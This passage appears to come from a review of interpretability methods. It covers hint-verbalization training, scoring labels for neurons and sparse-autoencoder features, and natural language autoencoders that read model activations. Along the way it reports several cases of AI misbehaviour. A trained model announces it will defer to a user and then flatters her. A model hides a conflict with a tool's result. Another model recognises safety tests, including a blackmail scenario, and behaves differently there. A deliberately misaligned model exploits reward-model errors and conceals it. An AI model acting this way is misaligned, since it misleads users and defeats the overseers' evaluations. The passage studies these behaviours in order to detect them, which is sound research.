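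G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the observer identifies, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly does not flag. If hints drive a tenth of the answers, an observer who never suspects a hint is 90% accurate but has a G-mean of 0. Across four datasets, training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%, and if hints drove a fifth of the answers, that rise in recall would add about 15 points to accuracy. Even measured in accuracy, then, the gain with hints is much larger than the gain on general questions.

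The 2-point gain also overstates how much the reasoning improved. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, Hase and Potts compared the observer with one that saw only the model's answers. On SNLI, the advantage from reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points, and on a set of questions about justice it grew from 1.5 to 3. On the other two datasets, which covered everyday ethics and law, the observer improved because the answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, there was no improvement.

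A planted hint is an easy case because one sentence admitting its influence is enough for a correct prediction. Rewriting succeeded almost every time with hints, but only 70% to 80% of the time with general questions, where the reasoning has to convey a rule that applies to new content. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite the same contrast as evidence that strong results with hints may overstate how well a method works in general.

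The trained models learned more than a stock phrase. Their low rate of false alarms shows that they usually admitted to an influence only when there was one, and they also improved on kinds of hint that were absent from training. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and gave its own reasons. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and then agreed with her anyway. The training rewards models for admitting to such deference but doesn't reward them for avoiding it.

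Hase and Potts also found that the skill did not transfer between hints and general questions in either direction. For Qwen3-235B, training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect.

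## Labels for neurons and features: predicting activity from a description

A round trip can also test a description of one small part of a model. Researchers give such parts short labels, such as "words for colours", and a decoder predicts from the label alone when the part will be active. The closer the predictions are to the recorded activity, the higher the label's score.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

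A neuron is a single unit in one layer of a network. For each token it produces one number, its activity. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to study a network one neuron at a time. A common explanation is that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them. Each concept would then correspond to a particular mixture of the neurons' activities, which is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

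A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for features. It converts an activation *x* into a much longer list *f* that consists mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

Loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the loss small. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity, so the network learns to rebuild each activation from only a few entries of *f*. Each entry is the activity of one feature, and the matching column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is that feature's direction. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies an SAE that turns each 3,584-number activation from Google's Gemma 2 model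 into 16,384 features. Typically fewer than 1% of an SAE's features are active at once.

An SAE is itself a round trip, but through numbers instead of text. As Šekrst and Geld point out, nothing in its training requires the features to be readable, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to. Kim and colleagues put the usual size at 16,384 to 262,144 features, while researchers typically inspect only around a hundred by hand, so the rest need automatic labels.

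### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters:

1. Run a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activity at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts that excite the neuron most, with the activity at each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
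3. Give another copy of GPT-4 the description and some test excerpts, and ask it to predict the activity at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

GPT-4 is the encoder in step 2 and the decoder in step 3, where it simulates the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to shades of red and GPT-4 labels it "words for colours". The table shows an invented sentence for testing this label.

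| Token | A | red | door | and | a | scarlet | gate | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activity | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Score = Σ (*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √[ Σ (*a* − *ā*)² · Σ (*s* − *s̄*)² ]

Here *a* is the actual activity at a token, *s* is the simulated activity, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages, 1.5 and 2.5. The top of the fraction is 90, and the two sums under the root are 62 and 150, so the score is 90/√(62 × 150), or 0.93.

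OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but most of those were "not very interesting". In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer. When Bills and colleagues searched the same layer for directions that were easy to label, the directions they found averaged 0.718. A low score can therefore result from either a bad label or a neuron that has no short description.

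Bills and colleagues also replaced a neuron's activity with the simulated activity while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how much the model's output changed. This takes a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation between simulated and real activity, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI lists several limitations. A short label can't describe a neuron with complicated behaviour. It also leaves out what the neuron's activity does later in the network. Even a high-scoring label may describe only a correlation and fail on other kinds of text. Suppose a neuron responds to temperatures, and most of the temperatures in the test excerpts occur in recipes. The label "cooking instructions" will predict the neuron's activity well on those excerpts but poorly on weather reports.

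### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The label "words for colours" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to reds. The score of 0.93 does not reflect this, because the excerpts that activate the neuron most tend to mention reds and no other colours. If the gate in the test sentence had been blue, the neuron would not have activated at that word, the simulator would still have predicted 10, and the score would have dropped to 0.65.

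Adding random excerpts rarely helps. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) consider a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses five excerpts that strongly excite the neuron and five random ones. If a share *p* of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that a random one exposes the mistake is

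1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If *p* is one in a thousand, that is about 0.5%. The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but it would still get a perfect score more than 99% of the time.

A label can also be too narrow. If a neuron responds strongly to "red" and weakly to "rust" and "wine", a label that mentions only "red" fits only the excerpts that activate the neuron most. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in SAE features. Labels written from only the most strongly activating excerpts were concise but less accurate on excerpts with weaker activity. Labels written from excerpts across the whole range of activity were more accurate there, but sometimes too vague to be useful.

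*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recalculated its simulation scores using only random excerpts and concluded that its features' high scores did not depend on choosing the excerpts with the strongest activations. This addresses the worry that labels are too narrow better than the worry that they are too broad, because random text rarely contains the cases that would expose the broad ones.

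### Precision, recall and interventions

To find both kinds of error, Huang and colleagues built tests around each label's meaning. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. Two scores follow:

Precision = words that the label covers and the neuron fires on / all tested words that the label covers

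Recall = words that the label covers and the neuron fires on / all tested words that the neuron fires on

Low precision means a label is too broad, and low recall means it is too narrow. The researchers tested 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only the top 0.6% of neurons reach. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

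These labels did much better than random ones. The combined score for precision and recall was 0.56 for the real pairs, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired labels with neurons at random. But among the 300, that score had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a label with a simulation score of 0.95 was no more reliable than one with 0.8. The recall test was also somewhat strict, because the researchers counted any activity above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had written the labels from the strongest activity.

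Some labels are too vague to test fairly. Huang and colleagues ask whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of the labels in the OpenAI collection contain the phrase "related to", so readers must decide for themselves what counts as related. Huang and colleagues suggest that labels might be better written in a programming language than in English.

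They then tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, copying their activity from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers tried such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. Swapping neurons chosen by their labels changed the answers about as often as swapping neurons chosen at random, except in a task with numbers, where it changed them somewhat more often.

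The labels failed to pick out suitable groups of neurons, even though such groups existed. No single neuron changed an answer in any of the tasks. But when the researchers chose groups directly by their activity, taking neurons that were active on the relevant words and quiet on others, those groups worked much better than the ones chosen by label.

### Detection, fuzzing and intervention scoring

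Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute when there are millions of features. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model reads the label and a passage, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. A label that names the right word but misses the required context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection.

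Another test, embedding, needs even less compute. It uses a small network to measure how similar the label is in meaning to passages that activate the feature and to passages that do not. Paulo and colleagues compared the tests with human ratings of 81 labels.

| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
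| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

All the costs except the one for embedding assume that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 does the scoring. Fuzzing agreed best with the human raters, but they judged how well a label fitted particular passages, so they too could have failed to notice when a label was too broad.

All these tests look for patterns in the text that activates a feature. Some features are easier to describe by their effect on what the model writes next. One feature in Gemma 2 makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6, where chance is 0.5. For such cases, Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring:

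*S* = E[ log *p*(*z* | text written with the feature changed) − log *p*(*z* | ordinary text) ]

Here *z* is the label and *p* is the probability that a separate language model assigns to it after reading the text. The score is high if changing the feature makes the model write text from which the label is easier to guess. Comparisons are fair only if the changes are equally strong, because a change strong enough to make the model repeat one word would make almost any feature easy to label. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some apparent failures of labelling came from describing what activates a feature instead of how it affects the model's output.

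### Generating inputs from the label

A tester can also create new inputs from the label and check whether the neuron responds. *CoSy*, which Kopf, Bommer and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for networks that process images. An image generator creates pictures from the label, and the score reflects how much more strongly the neuron responds to them than to ordinary pictures.

The generated pictures can contain things the label doesn't mention. Pictures of polar bears usually include snow, so a neuron that responds to snow could pass the test with the label "polar bears". Atkinson and Feucht describe a related test from the MAIA project that partly addresses this by mixing pictures made for competing labels. For each label, GPT-4 writes seven prompts for pictures that should excite the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures. Another copy of GPT-4 then uses each label to choose which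 of the combined prompts should excite the neuron most and least.

Generation and detection tend to miss opposite errors. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that labels that are too broad do badly on generation, while those that are too narrow do badly when the decoder has to recognise known activating examples. The following table illustrates this with a neuron that fires equally often on four words for red. It assumes that half of the detection passages activate the neuron, that the rest are random passages that mention no colours, and that one in five texts written from the label "words for colours" mentions a red.

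| Label | Generated texts that activate the neuron | Detection, random silent passages | Detection, silent passages about other colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word scarlet" | 100% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| "words for red" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "words for colours" | 20% | 100% | 50% |

Only the last column exposes both bad labels without any generated text. Hard negatives are passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the neuron. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They class a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as moderately supported if it correctly predicts which new passages activate the neuron and which don't. For stronger support, they ask for hard negatives, counterexamples and evidence that the label does not fit similar features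 equally well.

### Features of untrained networks

A feature's label can be good without revealing anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia, a family of openly available language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on versions of the same models with random parameters, which can't do anything useful with language. Llama 3.1 labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

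For the larger models, trained and random networks often had similar scores. As a further control, the researchers replaced every token entering a trained model with fresh random noise. The scores then fell to about chance, which shows that labels for arbitrary activity do not score well on the test.

This probably happens because a random network still receives the same numbers each time a given word appears, and its layers preserve much of that pattern. A feature can then respond to a single word, and the label "the word nature" will be true and easy to score. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as expected if features became more abstract, but stayed low in random networks.

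Heap and colleagues claim that a high average label score is insufficient evidence of learned computation, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models. They note that an earlier study of one-layer models found a clear difference between trained and random networks, and the gap in their own results was larger in the smallest models. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, considered the results valid but partly due to how the labels were produced and scored.

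The labels in this experiment may well have been faithful descriptions of when the features were active. But the control undermines the further inference that the model has learned a concept because a label naming it predicts a feature. That inference requires comparing the average score with the score for a random network, just as evaluating a summary requires comparing its score with the score without the summary.

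In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, they kept the feature directions close to their random starting directions. The labels for these features had an average detection accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The researchers take this as evidence that high label scores don't guarantee meaningful features.

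This comparison is less damaging than it looks because the restriction applied to *W*<sub>dec</sub>, which rebuilds the activation. *W*<sub>enc</sub>, which determines when a feature is active, was still trained freely, and label tests depend only on when the feature is active. The closer control is therefore the version in which *W*<sub>enc</sub> stayed random, where only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

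Their experiment with artificial data is stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction. They built activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an SAE had found. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, largely the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### How researchers score labels now

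Detection and fuzzing are still commonly used, usually with randomly chosen passages where the feature is inactive. Kim and colleagues combine them with the embedding test and label every feature with three different language models. Their software groups similar phrases from the three labels and measures how closely the labels agree. A person then inspects selected features, and a classifier extends those judgements to the rest.

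The purpose is to find out why a score is low. The label may have missed a spelling pattern or a shared topic, or the feature may respond to unrelated inputs. Two features may also divide one concept arbitrarily, in which case each can have a convincing label and a good score. Agreement among the three models is useful evidence, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect shared biases, so they also use the scores and human inspection.

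In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using their labels. They showed a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated it. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges called 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the original excerpts, compared with 83% for real activating excerpts, so poor imitation does not explain the failures.

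A feature labelled "harmful requests" could therefore have an excellent score and still miss many harmful requests. Someone using the feature to detect them would need to know how often it fails to activate on them, which the usual label score doesn't measure.

In some fields, researchers can compare labels with independent records. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a model that predicts protein structures. Each label names a type of amino acid (a building block of proteins) and the structural or functional setting in which the feature responds to it. When the researchers checked the two parts separately, five labels failed on the setting, although two of those failures rest on very few examples. The automated judge had mostly responded to the amino acid, so a label could pass even if the setting was wrong.

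Images allow a more direct test of a single property. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match features to concepts that people have marked in images, then use pairs of artificial images that differ in exactly one attribute. If a feature stands for that attribute, its activity should change between the two images. Other attributes that often occur with it can't cause the change, because they are the same in both images.

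Human ratings are still possible on a small scale. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) budgets about $2.20 per label for three raters and 180 inputs, with an expected error of 20% to 25% in the resulting correlation. At that price, checking one label per feature in an SAE with 262,144 features would cost about $577,000, whereas detection would cost about $1,500 at the rate Paulo and colleagues give.

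## Rebuilding activations from written descriptions

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features, and each feature needs a label before anyone can interpret the result. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describes the whole activation directly in English. Its decoder's task is harder than that of the decoders that test feature labels, because it must rebuild a vector with thousands of entries.

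### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The encoder is called the verbalizer and the decoder the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target model, the one whose activations the researchers want to read. Training changes the copies but not the target model.

The verbalizer is given a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector. A language model normally turns each token of its prompt into a vector before the first layer. At one placeholder token, the researchers replace this vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time, as it would any other reply.

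The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from. In the main Claude experiments, that layer was two thirds of the way through the model. The reconstructor processes the description, and a final linear step converts its own activation at the last token into the rebuilt vector.

### The loss and the fraction of variance explained

Training tries to minimise the average squared error:

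*L* = E[ ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² ]

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the vector the reconstructor makes from it. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. E is an average, as before.

A loss of 0.24 means little without knowing how much the activations vary. The fraction of variance explained therefore compares it with the error from always guessing the average activation *h̄*:

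FVE = 1 − *L* / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ]

The following example uses two activations with two entries each. Their average is (0.6, 0).

| Activation | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −1) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Mean | | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.64, or 0.625.

All the vectors in the example have length 1 because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to that length. Denamganaï points out that the comparison then depends only on direction. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the squared error is 2(1 − cos θ). The cosines in the example are 0.96 and 0.80, averaging 0.88, so cosine similarity can look much better than FVE for the same reconstructions.

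Denamganaï mainly objects that this loss compares each reconstruction with a single target. Training does not test whether a description rules out other activations, or whether a rival description would fit worse. A reconstruction close to its own activation is automatically far from very different ones, so the objection matters most for alternatives that differ in a small detail.

### Training

Untrained copies of the target model can't turn activations into text or text back into activations. Before training, the verbalizer has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last remaining token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each shortened passage. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summaries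 from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

To produce these summaries, the researchers prompted Opus 4.5 to imagine a language model reading the passage and to list the features that would matter most for predicting the next words. One passage broke off mid-name, at "the Annals of the Jos", and Opus 4.5 wrote that "Joseon Dynasty" had to follow. The researchers admit that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, never the activation. A finished NLA's descriptions can read like reports of a model's expectations, but that style comes from the warm start and is not evidence that the descriptions are right.

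The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The target model processes a batch of text, and the researchers record some of its activations.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and the description earns a reward based on the error.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that scored better than the others for the same activation.
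5. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets.

Steps 4 and 5 happen at the same time. The two models need different training because the reconstructor outputs numbers and the verbalizer outputs words. The reconstructor's numbers change smoothly as its parameters change, so calculus gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters. Words can't change by a small amount, so the verbalizer has to be trained by trying out whole descriptions and comparing their scores.

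The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives the two parts of the verbalizer's reward:

Reward = −log ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² − β · KL

Because of the logarithm, reducing the error from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the reward as much as reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. A verbalizer that drifts toward strange wording loses reward even if the reconstructor can use that wording. This penalty and the warm start keep the text close to ordinary English, since the loss itself does not require readable or true descriptions.

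The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. For Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

### Chalnev's version

In 2026, Chalnev independently developed a closely related method called cycle-consistent activation oracles. It also has a verbalizer and a reconstructor, a supervised warm start, and reinforcement learning with a penalty on unusual wording. The target model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For the warm start, Chalnev used the tasks of answering questions about activations and predicting nearby words instead of summaries.

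Chalnev judged that the descriptions are often plausible but lose a lot of information, and are usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation. In one example, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. The verbalizer had kept the structure of the event and replaced the details.

These descriptions still did very well on a matching test. When Chalnev rebuilt 1,000 activations from their descriptions, the nearest real activation was the right one 95.7% of the time. Denamganaï tested one of the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released, and the true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Chalnev regards the test mainly as confirmation that the cycle works. A description only has to be closer to its own activation than to those from unrelated texts,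 so even a vague one like "a girl gives away some objects" may pass.

In an arithmetic test, Chalnev took activations from just before Qwen3-8B answers a problem such as 4 × 7. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from an activation, identified the first digit of two-digit answers every time. The descriptions had the right first digit about half the time and never had the exact answer. The activation therefore held information about the answer that the verbalizer left out of its descriptions.

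### Informativeness during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions become more informative as the FVE rises. They built five evaluations in which the set-up determined what information an activation should contain, and checked whether the descriptions included it. They ran the evaluations at several stages of training for NLAs of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

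Evaluation scores improved for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so the NLA already had nearly all of its ability on that task after the warm start, before the round trip had influenced the text.

The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations. This is hard to explain because the target models and their training budgets differed. Still, it means FVE is better for tracking one NLA through training than for comparing NLAs of different models.

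The researchers also note that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tasks. The evaluations can therefore show that descriptions improve, but not that they contain anything a reader couldn't infer from the text.

### A fault traced to its training data

The most convincing use of an NLA was supported by evidence from outside it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, which suggested that the word wasn't the cause. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

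They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the language of the reply came up well before the model used it. Other foreign languages hardly came up, which rules out that the verbalizer simply mentions languages often.

The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. These examples support the hypothesis whether or not any single description was accurate.

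Anthropic recommends using NLAs in this way. Its researchers read the descriptions for themes instead of single claims, because the descriptions sometimes contain made-up details. They give more weight to a claim that recurs across several tokens, and they try to confirm a finding by independent methods before fully trusting it.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. There was no faulty data to find in this case, so the researchers checked the explanation with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. The graph supported the explanation. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question,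 and it contributed more to the output than the feature for the tool's answer.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in real use. Testers mostly notice this when the model writes down its suspicion. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and discovers a secret it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

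Nobody can observe directly whether the model believed it was being evaluated, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they had a language model grade the descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's response. If any of the 50 referred to an evaluation, they counted the transcript as showing awareness.

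| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of real use | More awareness | Over 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% for real coding sessions and under 1% for ordinary chats |
| Adding or subtracting a vector for "being tested" | More or less awareness | As expected on all six tests |
| Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic | Less awareness | Lower or equal on all 11 tests, with several differences small enough to be noise |

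On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The rate was 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

Two of the changes also alter the text that the model reads. Examination questions are often recognisable from their wording, so a verbalizer that works out the text from the activation could recognise a benchmark even if the target model had not. Some descriptions did name the benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that the verbalizer has less to draw its own conclusions from because it sees only one activation, not the whole conversation, but they call this speculation.

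Adding a vector avoids the problem because the prompt stays the same. The researchers made the vector from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a similar prompt without that statement. However, they added it to every layer, including the one that the verbalizer reads, so the result shows that the verbalizer can detect such information in an activation, but not that the information was there in ordinary runs. The evidence for that comes from the other two changes.

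The percentages also don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. Each transcript has 50 descriptions, so if each had the same independent chance of mentioning an evaluation, a chance of only 0.6% would be enough to flag 26% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparing tests or conditions.

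### The auditing game

The researchers also tested whether descriptions help an investigator. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier team had deliberately misaligned. That team first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 errors that all reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it did so.

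An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted as the auditor. To win, it had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a habit, such as adding chocolate, with the reason for it. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

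These results depend partly on which layer the NLA reads, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model might not choose the right one. This NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a relevant feature. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer included specific habits but not reward models. The NLA's value also depended on what else the agents could search. It gave no advantage when they could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented study, because they often found the study almost at once. When they could search the data from every stage, they mostly looked through the later stages, and the NLA raised their win rate.

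The NLA's training text did not include the invented documents, but both halves of the NLA started as copies of the misaligned model, which had learned them. So when a description named the Oxford study, that information may have come from the activation or from what the verbalizer had already learned. An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned can use the description either way, but it is faithful to the activation only if the information came from there.

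### Descriptions that paraphrase nearby text

Anyone who runs an NLA already has the text that produced the activation, so a description that only repeats or paraphrases that text may be true but reveal nothing about the model's processing.

The round trip rewards quotation, especially since the reconstructor starts out as the target model's own early layers and would compute almost the same activation from the same text. The length limit rules out a complete copy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that quotation does not dominate. They suggest that, with so few words available, describing the model's processing may help the reconstructor more than quoting, but they accept that more training could lead to more copying.

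Researchers have studied this problem most closely in activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on three kinds of task. The oracle answered questions about instructions the target model had received, made yes-or-no judgements such as whether a text was positive, and predicted the words just before or after the point in the text where an activation was taken. This training has no reconstructor, so it needs questions whose answers the researchers already know.

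The best evidence that oracles can recover information that isn't in the text comes from a game called Taboo. Researchers train a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without writing it. The oracle reads the activation at the marker where the model's reply begins, before the reply gives any hints, and names the word. Anthropic reports that oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on this and two of three other auditing tasks, although they were trained only on the original model, not the version with the secret.

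Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the same game in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's activation from the Taboo model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested. Subtraction should remove much of what the two activations share, including information about any text both models read, so the verbalizer probably did not find the word by paraphrasing that text.

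Results on other tasks are easier to explain away. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined a common test in which a verbalizer reads activations from a text and answers a factual question, such as which currency a country uses. The paper compared two methods with a baseline in which the same language model read the text and the question, without any activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

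| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into an untrained copy | 38% | 27% |
| The model reads the text, with no activations | 64% | 68% |

Neither method beat the baseline on average. They might still have been reading something from the activations, but this test can't show it.

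Li and colleagues then tested whether the verbalizer could be answering questions by recovering the input text from the activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. Its answers were also right 64% of the time on average, so the activations contain enough of the text to explain the trained verbalizer's results. In another experiment, the verbalizer had learned facts that the target model had not, and it often answered with those facts, wrongly attributing them to the target model.

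Anthropic describes a subtler version of this error. A model may encode several details about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this itself and report it as the model's belief.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls the recovery of nearby text "text inversion" and describes three tasks where text inversion can't help. The oracle's accuracy was at or near chance on all three. In one, it had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In another, it could not reliably tell ordinary reasoning from written reasoning that never mentioned the user even though the model had changed its answer to suit them. In the third, it could not identify what information was missing from a logic puzzle. It did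 better at detecting when researchers had slightly altered a model's activations, and could do so before the change was visible in the model's text.

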